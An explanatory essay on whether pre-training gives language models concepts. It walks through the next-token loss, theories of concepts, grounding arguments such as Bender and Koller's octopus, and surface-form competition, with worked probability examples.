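# Whether pre-training can give language models concepts, and how one could tell

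## How language models are pre-trained and what a concept is

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Most of the information in such a model comes from pre-training, the first and longest stage of its training, in which engineers adjust it to predict a very large collection of text. Researchers disagree about whether a model that continues sentences well has acquired concepts, such as what a bird is or what makes a poem a haiku, or has only stored many links between words. Settling this requires knowing how pre-training works and what a concept is, and there is much less agreement about what a concept is.

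### Learning by prediction

A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. It passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic that mix in information from the surrounding text, so by the later layers the numbers for a token depend on its context. Context matters because two words can be interchangeable in one sentence but not in another. *Towards Concept-Aware Large Language Models* (Shani, Vreeken and Shahaf, 2023) gives the example of "snow" and "blizzard", which are nearly interchangeable in a sentence about failing to get home for the holidays, but not before the word "cones". Researchers usually measure how alike two embeddings are by the angle between them (cosine similarity). Many experiments on concepts test whether this similarity tracks similarity in meaning.

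After the last layer the model puts out its probabilities for the next token. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, take the opening "So long and thanks for" and simplify the vocabulary to four candidates: "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. In the training text the next word is "all". The loss, which is the number that training tries to make small, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to this actual next token:

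loss = −ln 0.44 ≈ 0.82

If the text had continued with "that", the loss would have been −ln 0.08, or about 2.53. A model that had been certain of "all" would have had a loss of zero. The training program averages the loss over all the positions in a batch of text, then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average. The embeddings are among those weights, so training also gives them values that help predict upcoming words. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct answer at each position is the word that comes next in the text. The method can therefore use collections as large as Dolma, an open English corpus of three trillion tokens.

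The loss at each position depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that came next. In the example, the loss would be 0.82 whether the other 0.56 went to sensible alternatives or to nonsense. *Conceptizer* (2026) proposes a different objective because next-token prediction steers a model toward one target at each position, although "safety", "protection" and "security" may express the same meaning there. This effect is weaker over a whole corpus, because similar contexts appear with different continuations, and a model gets the lowest average loss by spreading its probability in proportion to how often each continuation occurs.

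Jurafsky and Martin use example sentences to show what a model could learn by predicting the next word. Predicting "flowers" after a mention of roses, dahlias and peonies could teach it that these are kinds of flower. Predicting "enormous" in "The room wasn't just big it was enormous" could teach it about a scale of size. But if the corpus often follows "The professor said that" with "he", the model may come to associate professors with men. The loss doesn't distinguish between learning a category, a scale and a stereotype. A model could therefore give "flowers" a high probability because it grasps the category or because these words often occur together.

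(Some models that appear in older experiments, BERT among them, learned to fill in a hidden word from the text on both sides of it. The idea is close to next-token prediction, but these models do not generate text.)

### Base models and the models people use

A base model is a model that has only been pre-trained. It continues the text it is given, even when that text is a question. Anthropic's glossary describes pre-trained models as "not inherently good at answering questions or following instructions". Developers therefore train them further, which is called post-training. Jurafsky and Martin describe two stages of it. In instruction tuning, developers train the model to predict good responses to requests, using the same kind of loss as in pre-training. In preference alignment, people mark which of two responses is better, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the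 preferred kind. Developers may also use reinforcement learning to improve the model's reasoning. Because of post-training, *How Developers Steer Language Model Outputs*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls next-word prediction "an incomplete description" of most models in use.

If an assistant sorts birds from fish correctly, the ability may come from pre-training, post-training or both, and an experiment on the finished assistant cannot separate their effects. Base models give clearer evidence about pre-training, and researchers can test one without relying on it to answer a question. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, one feeds in the words "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and compares the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. Another way to separate the effects is to compare the same model before and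 after post-training.

### What a concept is

Concepts let people categorise new things and apply what they know about familiar ones. Noba's *Categories and Concepts*, a psychology teaching text, gives the example of someone who walks into an unfamiliar classroom and knows what the chairs and the projector are and what to do with them. If they hear that this projector has a halogen bulb, they will tend to expect one in other projectors too. People can also combine concepts to imagine things unlike any they have seen, such as the cow with pink zebra stripes in Parab's *Towards a universal language of concepts* (2026).

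People can acquire a concept from very little information. Parab cites experiments in which three-year-olds learned the meaning of a word from one example. In *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, Rule and Piantadosi (2025) teach readers a new concept in one sentence by explaining that fierljeppen is a Dutch sport in which players jump onto a pivoting pole and try to vault as far as they can across a canal. Pre-training, by contrast, takes an enormous amount of text. But a pre-trained model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, so one can look for learning from few cases in models too.

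Philosophers disagree about what sort of thing a concept is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes three main views: a concept is a representation in the mind, an ability (such as telling cats from non-cats and drawing inferences about cats), or an abstract object, roughly the meaning of a word. A workable definition for the dispute over language models draws on the first two views, in which a concept is a reusable representation of a kind, property or rule that lets its holder recognise instances, draw inferences and handle new cases.

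According to the classical theory, such a representation contains a definition. The concept BACHELOR, for example, consists of UNMARRIED and MAN, and it applies to something if and only if that thing meets both conditions. The theory is attractive because the same parts explain how people learn the concept, how they apply it and what it refers to. But most proposed definitions have counterexamples. A dog that has lost a leg or its bark is still a dog, so a definition of DOG cannot require four legs or barking. Philosophers have also tried for decades to define knowledge without agreeing on a definition.

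Eleanor Rosch's work in the 1970s gave psychologists an alternative. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, took six everyday categories, including fruit, furniture and vehicles, with 20 members in each, and had 400 students list the members' attributes. Four of the categories had a single attribute that was true of all 20 members, and the other two had none. The attribute common to all fruit was "you eat it", which is also true of many other things. The members of a category were linked by a large number of attributes that some of them shared and others lacked. People had also rated how good an example each member was, which psychologists call its typicality, and the members with the most widely shared attributes were the ones rated highest. A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, and people categorise typical members faster and learn them earlier. Familiarity explains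 only a little of why some members are more typical than others. In Noba's example, a person may see a rug and a table every day and still find the table a much better example of furniture.

According to the prototype theory that grew out of these findings, a concept is a weighted summary of typical properties, and a thing falls under the concept if it matches the summary well enough. Exemplar theorists think people compare a new thing with remembered examples instead of a summary. Both theories fit quick judgments well, but similarity can't explain why most people, including children, say that a dog surgically altered to look like a raccoon is still a dog. Some psychologists conclude that concepts work more like terms in a small theory, in this case one in which hidden biological properties determine what an animal is. It is also hard to explain how prototypes combine, since the typical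 pet fish is brightly coloured but typical pets and typical fish are not.

Another tradition, mostly in philosophy, defines a concept by its role in inference. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics*, having the concept VIXEN means being prepared to infer "x is a vixen" from "x is a female fox", and then to infer "x is a mammal". Defenders of this view argue that responding to things in the world is not enough, because a thermostat does that, and that someone who has the concept RED must also know that red things are coloured and not blue. Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, explicitly counts a symbol's role inside a computer as well as inside a brain, and includes the effects that a thought would have had in different circumstances.

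This theory comes in two versions. On the narrow version, a concept is made up only of moves from one piece of language to another. These can all appear in text, so there is no obstacle in principle to learning a concept from text. On the broad version, a concept also includes the moves from perception into language and from language into action, so a system that has only ever had text lacks part of a concept like RED. Both versions face the objection that people differ in their beliefs and so in the inferences they will make, from which it seems to follow that no two people share any concept. The usual reply is that sharing a concept requires only similar roles, though critics answer that one cannot judge two roles similar without already assuming some shared concepts.

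This argument remains unsettled. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, psychologists have gradually come to accept that prototypes, examples and small theories all play a part in how people categorise and infer, and that people use different ones on different occasions. An experiment on a language model will therefore usually test one of the things concepts do, and a model may pass a test of definitions but fail a test of combining concepts.

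The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that nobody learns concepts. He held that learning a concept means testing a hypothesis about it, and that a learner can't frame the hypothesis "these are the green or triangular things" without already having the concept GREEN OR TRIANGULAR. Rule and Piantadosi reject his conclusion, but explain that his reasoning extends to neural networks, because the designer fixes the space of possible weights beforehand and training only selects among them. The argument therefore counts against learning in childhood as much as against pre-training, and does little to distinguish people from models. One of their replies, that having a concept is a matter of degree, is more useful here.

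### Memorised association

Suppose a student can correctly define a haiku as three lines of five, seven and five syllables, but can't pick out the haiku from ten short poems. When told to write one, the student produces lines of the wrong length without noticing. This student has a memorised association, which is a stored link between strings or contexts that gives right answers near the cases already seen, without representing what those cases have in common.

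In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) treat the haiku as a concept because its rules apply to any poem, whereas the year of Abraham Lincoln's birth is a single fact that doesn't generalise. They argue that people misunderstand a concept in only a few, regular ways. For example, someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A good definition is therefore strong evidence that a person understands the concept, and teachers can use short exams. A good definition from a model is weaker evidence, because nobody has a comparable reason to expect the model's mistakes to fall into the same few patterns.

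Storing examples is compatible with having a concept. If exemplar theorists are right, people store examples too. Having the concept depends on whether the stored examples carry over to new cases in the respects that matter.

### Three questions and three views

People discussing machine understanding often confuse three separate questions: whether a model has concepts, whether they are like human concepts, and whether the model is conscious. A model might sort every animal correctly and reason soundly about birds while treating penguins as no less typical than robins. It would have a concept of birds, though not quite the human one. Conversely, a model might reproduce human ratings of typicality because robins appear so often in sentences about birds, but fail whenever it had to use the concept.

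Consciousness is harder to separate from concepts, because some definitions of a concept include it. The entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines concepts as elements of deliberate conscious thought, so on a strict reading an unconscious system could not have any. According to the same entry, though, concepts might also occur in unconscious processing. It also describes research on animals that looks for responses that generalise across a category. The working definition above doesn't mention consciousness, and the question here is only whether models have concepts and how closely these resemble human ones.

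There are three main views of what pre-training contributes. Some researchers think text alone cannot supply concepts, because it connects words with other words and lacks grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing in the world it is about. Others, including Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026) in *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, think the problem is the training objective. It treats "placed", "put" and "attached" as competing answers in a sentence about where a sticker can go, and they expect an objective that rewards the shared meaning to produce better concepts. A third group thinks next-token prediction can already produce concepts, because a model has to represent how the things described in a text are related to predict the text well.

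## The view that text alone cannot supply concepts

Researchers who hold this view accept that a model can learn from text which words go together and which can replace each other, but they deny that it can learn from this what the words refer to. Most of their arguments concern the meaning of words, but they also apply to concepts. Recognising instances is part of having a concept, and a system that can't connect the word "coconut" with coconuts can't recognise one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 survey in which roughly half of researchers in language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

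### Symbols explained by more symbols

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with a rule book for handling Chinese symbols. The person follows the rules and gives fluent answers to questions without understanding either. Searle concluded that handling symbols by rule is not enough for meaning. A common reply is that the person is only one part of the system, and the whole system could understand Chinese even if that part doesn't. Searle's argument also applies to every computer program, including one that controls a camera, so it doesn't identify a problem specific to text.

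"The Symbol Grounding Problem" (Stevan Harnad, 1990) argues that symbols can't get their meaning from other symbols alone. Harnad compared a system that has only symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads to more Chinese words, so the learner never finds out what any of them mean. Harnad thought perception had to connect some symbols to things that are not symbols. The comparison doesn't quite fit a language model, since a corpus also records how people used words while dealing with the world. The later dispute is largely about how much that record helps.

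### The octopus argument

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, turned the grounding problem into an argument about language models. They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, and meaning as a relation between forms and something outside language:

M ⊆ E × I

Bender and Koller treat meaning as a relation M between expressions and communicative intents, the things speakers want to get across. M contains the pair (e, i) if people can use the expression e to convey the intent i, and understanding e means working out the right i. Someone who says "Open the window!" has an intent that involves an actual window. A language model is trained on expressions but never on intents, so Bender and Koller infer that no amount of text gives it enough to learn M.

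They support this last step with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus, which can't see the islands, taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. It also notices that some words turn up in similar contexts. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

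As long as A only wants to chat, the octopus can pass as B. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks how B got on with it. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so it couldn't build the catapult even if it had the materials. But the message resembles earlier ones about mangos and nails, to which B often replied "Cool idea, great job!", so the octopus sends that. A may well be satisfied, but only because A assumes that a person meant something by the reply. Finally a bear chases A, who has a few sticks and asks for help making a weapon. The octopus fails because this task requires it to connect words with things.

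Bender and Koller also cite studies of children. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and English-learning infants picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from a live speaker but not from a recording. These findings show how children learn, but they are weak evidence about a learner that gets trillions of words.

The octopus story makes one claim about behaviour and another about reference, and the claim about behaviour has not held up. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to be found out because people keep having new things to say, and it would have to memorise infinitely many replies. They tried the bear emergency on GPT-2, a 2019 model, and got "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's assistants handle such requests easily, and van Duijn and colleagues note that current models can pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell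 a machine from a person by conversation. Bender and Koller were wrong to treat memorised replies as the only alternative to knowing what words mean, because a model that has learned general patterns about bears, sticks and weapons can answer a request nobody has made before.

An octopus that gave excellent advice on catapults still couldn't pick out the coconut from a row of objects, so its good advice would not count against the claim about reference.

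Bender and Koller isolate this point with two further examples. In one, a model trains on all the Java code on GitHub and is then asked to run a program. In the other, it trains on English text and, separately, on unlabelled photos, and is then asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller call these tests ridiculous because the training data lack what the tests require. Colleagues objected that code on GitHub includes unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs. Bender and Koller agreed that a learner equipped to interpret these would have partial grounding. This seems a large concession. Post-training in which a model runs its code and receives the result is not training on form alone, so the argument applies most directly to base models.

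### Whether a model can inherit reference

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) argue that a speaker can refer to a thing without having had any contact with it. Suppose Lucy, who has never heard of the mathematician Peano, reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which Gödel actually proved. When she repeats this to her teacher, she says something false about Peano, so she must be referring to him, even though her only belief about him is wrong. She can refer to him because she got the name from a community that uses it for him. A language model gets its words from the same community. The text it trains on consists of forms with a history of meaningful use, and Mandelkern and Linzen think this history is enough to fix what the model's words refer to.

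If they are right, the octopus refers to coconuts whenever it sends the word "coconut", because it picked the word up from A and B. But Lucy's case also shows that this requires little knowledge, since she knows almost nothing about Peano and couldn't recognise him. Inherited reference could therefore make a model's words be about coconuts even if the model had little concept of a coconut.

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, start from the same dependence on human speakers but are more sceptical. In their analysis, people can check claims against their own experience of the world, whereas a model has only text that people wrote, and a person must then interpret its output. They conclude that models get around the grounding problem without solving it, by using content that people have already grounded.

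### The argument from communicative intentions

Borrowing a word may also require more than exposure to it. The philosopher Saul Kripke pointed out that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not referring to the emperor. To borrow the name's reference, a speaker must intend to use it as others do. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) generalize this requirement in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions, that language models have no such intentions, and that their outputs are therefore meaningless.

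In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example for the first premise, Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she thinks she sees the animal. The object is actually a piece of sports equipment, as everyone else can see, so her listeners take her to mean the equipment. Most people would still judge that she said something false. Her intention therefore settles what "bat" meant, even when every listener has good reason to understand it differently. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to pronouns, to words like "tall" (tall for a five-year-old, or for a person?) and then to all words, since any set of sounds could have belonged to countless other languages. The intention need not be conscious. Sita only needs to have two concepts, one for each kind of bat, and to say the word because of one of them.

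They give three reasons for the second premise. The program that cuts text into tokens uses frequency, so the tokens often don't match units of meaning. Training rewards only predicting tokens, so if a model intends anything, it intends to predict tokens. And "bat" gets the same list of numbers whether it means the animal or the equipment.

This last reason holds only for the embedding at the input, because later layers add information from the context. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, notes that the representation of "play" differs between "the children play" and "theatrical play". A model can therefore have a separate internal state for each kind of bat, and one of these states can lead it to produce the word. That comes close to Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own description of an unconscious intention. They could still deny that either state is about bats, but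 the disagreement would then be about grounding again rather than intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a language model's outputs depend on the statistics of its training text and not on what the text means. They imagine a community that speaks English*, which has the same sentences as English in the same proportions but gives them very different meanings. A model trained on English* would end up with the same weights as one trained on English and would write the same things. They use this case against Lederman and Mahowald (2024), who compare a language model to a photocopier. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* means what the book means, although the copier intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree about the photocopy, because copying preserves the meaning of the original, but they don't think a model that composes new sentences preserves meaning in this way.

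Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain why the outputs still seem meaningful by comparing them to an ant's trail in the sand that happens to look like an English sentence. A passer-by reads it as if somebody had written it. People can even learn from meaningless outputs, because when they ask whether any mammals fly and get an answer about bats, only one reading makes sense.

Even if all of this is correct, it doesn't follow that models lack concepts. The argument is mainly about whether a model can say something with the intention to communicate. A system could have concepts without that intention, because recognising instances, drawing inferences and handling new cases don't require it, and an animal that never communicates might do all three.

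### The ambiguity barrier

Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, rests a whole argument on a case much like English*. Nissani treats a language as a mapping between a set of concepts K and a set of words W of the same size, with one word for each concept:

L: K → W and L⁻¹: W → K

There is also a table P, which gives the probability of each word after each context. People learn all of these, but a language model gets the words in advance and learns only P.

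Two communities could live in worlds so different that they share no concepts. Nissani's example is humans and a species of intelligent, talking ants. The two might happen to have the same number of concepts, and so the same number of words, and almost equal probability tables. Since the sounds of words are arbitrary, the ants could switch to the human ones without changing anything else. The two communities would then produce the same text about different things. Learning P from the human text would therefore not determine whether a model's words stood for human concepts in K or ant concepts in K′. Humans and ants don't have this problem, because each has also learned its own mapping from words to concepts. Nissani concludes that a model's words are completely detached from concepts.

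Much depends on whether the two tables could be equal. Nissani relies on the principle that whatever exists is possible, but the existence of the human table shows that human concepts can produce it, not that an entirely different set of concepts could. The contexts in P are long stretches of text that include counting, instructions and stories, and the more relations the text records, the harder it is to find other things that would fit them all. Nissani's model also leaves out synonyms and words with several meanings, which would add constraints, though Nissani doubts that they matter. The argument also assumes that a model learns nothing like K, which researchers who think prediction can produce concepts would deny.

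A weaker but more plausible conclusion is that relations among words don't by themselves determine what the words are about, since the same pattern of relations could fit more than one set of things. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that because the model's text came from humans, its words are about the things people use those words to talk about, even if nothing inside the model settles the matter. People who think that understanding has to come from what is inside the model won't accept this.

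### Structural correspondence

Another reply is that a language model's internal states might correspond in structure to things in the world. They do so if the states and things can be paired so that relations among the things carry over to relations among the states. Rat brains provide an example. Certain cells each become active in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together, so the pattern of shared activity works like a map. Several models of how rats plan routes include the assumption that rats use this map.

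Models trained only on text have such correspondences too. Abdou and colleagues (2021) found a modest but statistically significant match between a standard three-dimensional chart of perceived colours and the internal activity that colour words produced in BERT and two similar models. Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave GPT-3 a few examples of direction words such as "left" and "north" in a grid drawn in text, and it then used other direction words correctly. It could also do this when they rotated the grid, but not when they scrambled which word went with which direction. GPT-3 therefore seems to have learned a structure from text that matched the structure of space well enough for a few examples to connect the two.

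Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, objects that correspondences are too easy to find. Distances among patterns of activity in a frog's brain might match distances among asteroids in another galaxy by chance, but the frog's brain wouldn't therefore represent asteroids. A model's states might also match colours only because they match the statistics of colour words, which match colours. Williams therefore requires the system to exploit the correspondence, meaning that its processing must depend on the relations among its states, and its success must depend on how well those relations match the things represented.

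Some evidence comes from how models process text internally. Merullo and colleagues (2024) found that when a model answered a question about Poland's capital, certain layers added a particular list of numbers to its internal state, which changed the answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same numbers when the model was about to say "China" made it say "Beijing" instead. The method was unreliable and had no effect in 37% of cases.

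Success is harder to establish, because one first has to identify the model's task. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anybody hears about it. A model that still outputs "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name the capital, but succeeds if its task is to predict what people write. Williams thinks training determines the task. Pre-training rewards the likely next token whether or not the text is true, so a base model's task is prediction. Preference alignment rewards answers partly for being true, which gives the model a task that involves the world.

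Coelho Mollo and Millière reach a similar conclusion in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). They hold that internal states represent things in the world if training has given them the function of doing so. On such a view, post-training could change what a model's states are about without changing the states much. Schüle thinks it more likely that post-training mostly adjusts outputs and leaves the model's grasp of meaning unchanged, since early GPT models had similar abilities without it.

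None of this rules out representations of the world in a base model. A model might work out the true capital in order to predict the text, even when imitating somebody who is bad at geography. Williams proposes a test using cases where facts and word statistics differ. Australia is probably one such case, since people are likely to mention it more often with Sydney than with Canberra. Researchers would shift the model's internal states toward the real geography, then toward the word statistics, and see which shift improved its predictions more.

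Chen and colleagues (2023) did about half of this. When they shifted two base models' internal states for cities away from the true coordinates, the models became much worse at naming the right country. Shifting the states closer to the true coordinates helped a little. But they didn't try the shift toward word statistics, and they scored the answers by whether they were true, although by Williams's reasoning a base model's success is a matter of probability. Their result makes it likely that the models used something like a map, but we can't tell from it whether the map was of places or of the ways people write about places.

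### Text models and image models

If text contains much of the world's structure, models trained on text and models trained on images should end up organised in similar ways. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) reviews many studies that find this similarity. The usual method is to measure how similar each pair of items in a set is within the text model, do the same within the image model, and compare the results. For example, both models might put cats closer to dogs than to trucks, even though the numbers they use to represent a cat are unrelated.

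The match can be close enough to pair words with images. Aho and colleagues gave a simulated learner a few concepts for which it knew both the word and the image, then showed it two new words and two new images. It had to pair them by comparing their similarities to the concepts it knew. It was right about 80% of the time with about 21 known concepts, and about 90% with 83. Schnaus and colleagues used no known pairs. They matched a language model's representations to a vision model's by structure alone, and the resulting classifier correctly labeled 51.1% of the pictures in a standard ten-category test, compared with 10% for guessing.

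Huh and colleagues suggest that embeddings of different languages and of images share structure because models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's forms. Ramidi and Scharp reply that the shared structure includes things that don't exist. "Dragon" is near "serpent" and "monster" in English embeddings, and the corresponding words are also close together in Portuguese, as are pictures of these creatures. Ramidi and Scharp prefer Søgaard's explanation that text and images both reflect what people experience together. For example, people who describe a hike use "mountain", "trail" and "camping" together, and their photos show the same combinations. Ramidi and Scharp also warn that the methods for producing embeddings may impose some of the similarity.

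Similar structure alone is not enough to answer the octopus argument. A match between a text model and an image model shows which points in one correspond to which points in the other. To get from the word "coconut" to coconuts, something still has to connect one of the models to the world, and the octopus has only text. Ramidi and Scharp's own solution is to give it a camera, which may well work but means that it no longer has only text. The octopus could then try different ways of matching its pictures to A and B's words until it found one that fitted, and might eventually produce a picture of a coconut without having seen a coconut.

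The matching results are stronger evidence against Bender and Koller's case of the unlabelled photos. They held that English sentences contain no information about which things in the world a speaker might be referring to, so a model with text and separate photos could not connect the two. Schnaus and colleagues connected them about half the time. They used only ten categories and set up the matching themselves, but the information must have been in the text. Text seems not to give a learner a link to the world, but to supply most of what it needs to use one.

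Bender and Koller acknowledged that a system trained only on separate texts in two languages would seem to contradict their view if it translated as well as a system trained with translations. Lample and colleagues achieved this for single words in common language pairs such as English and Spanish. Bender and Koller reply that accurate translation may not require understanding.

### What text leaves out

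*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) measured which parts of human concepts models fail to reproduce. The researchers compared several language models' representations of about 4,442 words with existing human ratings of the same words from two surveys, the Glasgow Norms (829 people) and the Lancaster Norms (3,500 people). Some ratings concern features that don't depend directly on the senses or on movement, such as how emotional a word is. Others concern how strongly people experience a thing through each sense, or through action with a part of the body.

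They also compared how the words relate to one another. The Hong Kong Polytechnic University, where some of the team work, gives the example that pasta and roses may get similar ratings for smell, but pasta is closer to noodles in look and taste. A model could get many single ratings roughly right and still miss this pattern. The models matched people best on features that don't involve the senses or movement, less well on sensory features, and only minimally on motor features.

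Training on images partly narrowed the gap. GPT-4 and Gemini, which were trained on both images and text, were more similar to people than GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which were trained only on text, and the improvement showed up in features related to vision. This is not a controlled comparison, because GPT-4 is also stronger than GPT-3.5 in other ways, but there is no particular reason to expect general improvements to show up in vision. OpenAI had also post-trained both of its models, so the result isn't evidence about pre-training alone.

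One would expect this order if text conveys less of what people learn through their bodies. It is weaker evidence that models lack the concepts altogether, since someone who has never cooked might misjudge how much people use their hands with pasta and still know what pasta is.

Images can't supply everything that text lacks, since a picture of a kick doesn't contain the feeling of kicking. Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* that symbols need a consistent connection with something outside themselves, but that a digital environment can provide it if a system can act there and observe the results. They accept that physical intuition may require a body, but deny that intelligence requires physical intuition. By this reasoning, a model that creates and deletes files could have a grounded concept of a file, though most of its information about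 kicking would still come from what people have written.

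## The view that next-token prediction is the wrong training objective

Some researchers think that text may contain enough information for a model to learn concepts, but that next-token prediction extracts it poorly because it rewards exact wording. They argue that people think in concepts and can express the same concept in different words. *Beyond Tokens* (Iyer, Somani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "mom", "mommy" and "mother", which all express the concept MOTHER. When the next word in the training text is "mother", assigning probability to "mom" does not lower the model's loss.

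Shani and colleagues made this argument in 2023 and applied it to more than synonyms. In their sentence about not getting home for the holidays, "snow", "blizzard", "weather" and "slippery roads" would fit equally well. These differ in meaning, but here they all stand for weather that makes driving dangerous, and Shani and colleagues believe a model should treat them as one concept. A thesaurus can't supply such groups because they depend on context; "blizzard" can replace "snow" in this sentence but not in "snow cones".

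A draft of *Beyond Tokens* adds that post-training doesn't fix the problem, since models still learn mainly to predict tokens. That is a fair description of pre-training, but it seems too strong for preference alignment, which rewards whole responses, so two wordings of a good answer can both score well.

### Surface-form competition

A model's probabilities have to add up to 1, so different ways of saying the same thing take probability from each other. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, named this effect. Shani and colleagues illustrate it with the sentence "I went to the parent teacher conference with my", where the last word is missing. Suppose a model gives these probabilities (the numbers are invented):

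| Next word | Probability |
|---|---|
| teacher | 0.18 |
| mom | 0.14 |
| mother | 0.12 |
| dad | 0.09 |
| father | 0.07 |
| all other words | 0.40 |

"Teacher" is the most likely single word, with a probability of 0.18, but the four words for a parent have a combined probability of 0.14 + 0.12 + 0.09 + 0.07 = 0.42. A program that always picks the most likely word will write "teacher", while one that draws words at random in proportion to their probabilities will write a word for a parent more than twice as often as "teacher".

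So the competition distorts the choice of a single best word, but adding up the probabilities still reveals the preference for a parent. Holtzman and colleagues concluded that researchers were underestimating language models on multiple-choice tests, in which researchers compare the probabilities of the listed answers. One question asks what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use. "Bathtub" is a natural answer but isn't on the list, and the probability it takes leaves less for the correct option, "whirlpool bath", which may then lose to "puddle". Similarly, GPT-3 chose "USA" over "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but chose "Canada" when the other option was "U.S. of A."

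Holtzman and colleagues corrected for this by dividing each answer's probability by its probability after a generic lead-in, such as "the answer is:".

score(answer) = P(answer | question) / P(answer | generic lead-in)

A rare phrase like "whirlpool bath" then no longer scores lower just because it is rare. With this score, the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy rose from 61.0% to 66.7% on a test of common sense and from 33.2% to 58.0% on a test of elementary science, with no change to its weights.

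It is less clear how much of this gain came from removing competition between synonyms. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) showed in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that unlisted answers can change the result only if their total probability is at least as large as the gap between the top two listed answers. If "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, the remaining 0.10 can't close the 0.20 gap, even if all of it belongs to synonyms of "puddle".

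Wiegreffe and colleagues then put the answer options in the prompt, along with two solved examples. For models that developers had trained to follow instructions, competition between synonyms could now have affected at most 5% of the answers. Such competition explains some wrong answers, but accuracy didn't always go up after this change, and for some models with only next-token training it went down.

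### What the loss rewards over a whole corpus

A more serious objection is that the next-token loss teaches models the wrong thing. *Conceptizer* gives the example of a text that reads "practice the following sun", where the next word is "safety". A model assigns "safety" and "protection" a probability of 32% each. Training on this passage raises the probability of "safety" and lowers that of "protection", although either word would fit.

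A model computes a score for every token and then converts the scores into probabilities. If p is a token's current probability, the loss pushes the score of the actual next token up in proportion to 1 − p, and the score of every other token down in proportion to p. The loss doesn't penalize the other tokens directly. As *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) explains, they go down because the probabilities must add up to 1. "Protection" is pushed down by 0.32, while a nonsensical word with almost no probability is barely pushed at all. On a single passage, then, the complaint is correct and even understated, since the best synonym is pushed down hardest.

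But a corpus contains many passages. Suppose that 100 of them have the same context, and that "mother" comes next in 60 and "mom" in 40. If the model gives "mom" a probability of 0.4, each of the 40 passages pushes "mom" up by 0.6, for a total of 24, and each of the other 60 pushes it down by 0.4, which also makes 24. The pushes cancel. In general, if a word follows a context with frequency q and the model gives it probability p, the average push is

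q(1 − p) − (1 − q)p = q − p

which is zero only when the model's probability equals the true frequency. A model that gives "mother" 0.6 and "mom" 0.4 has an average loss of 0.67 on these passages. If it drove "mom" down to 0.01 and gave "mother" the rest, its average loss would be 1.85. So over the whole corpus the loss punishes a model for driving out a synonym.

A loss is strictly proper if its expected value is lowest only when the predicted probabilities match the true frequencies. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), the logarithmic loss is, apart from rescaling, the only strictly proper loss that depends solely on the predicted probability of the token that occurred. Others, such as the Brier score, depend on the probabilities of all the tokens. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) trains language models with these other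 losses, but they are also lowest at the true frequencies and contain no more information than the logarithmic loss about which words are synonyms.

Even *Conceptizer*'s own example fits this reply. After 50,000 steps of further training with the ordinary loss, a small Llama model gave "protection" 39% and "safety" 34%, although the passage that said "safety" was in its training data. (Its developers had already turned this model into an assistant, so the figures don't show what pre-training alone does.)

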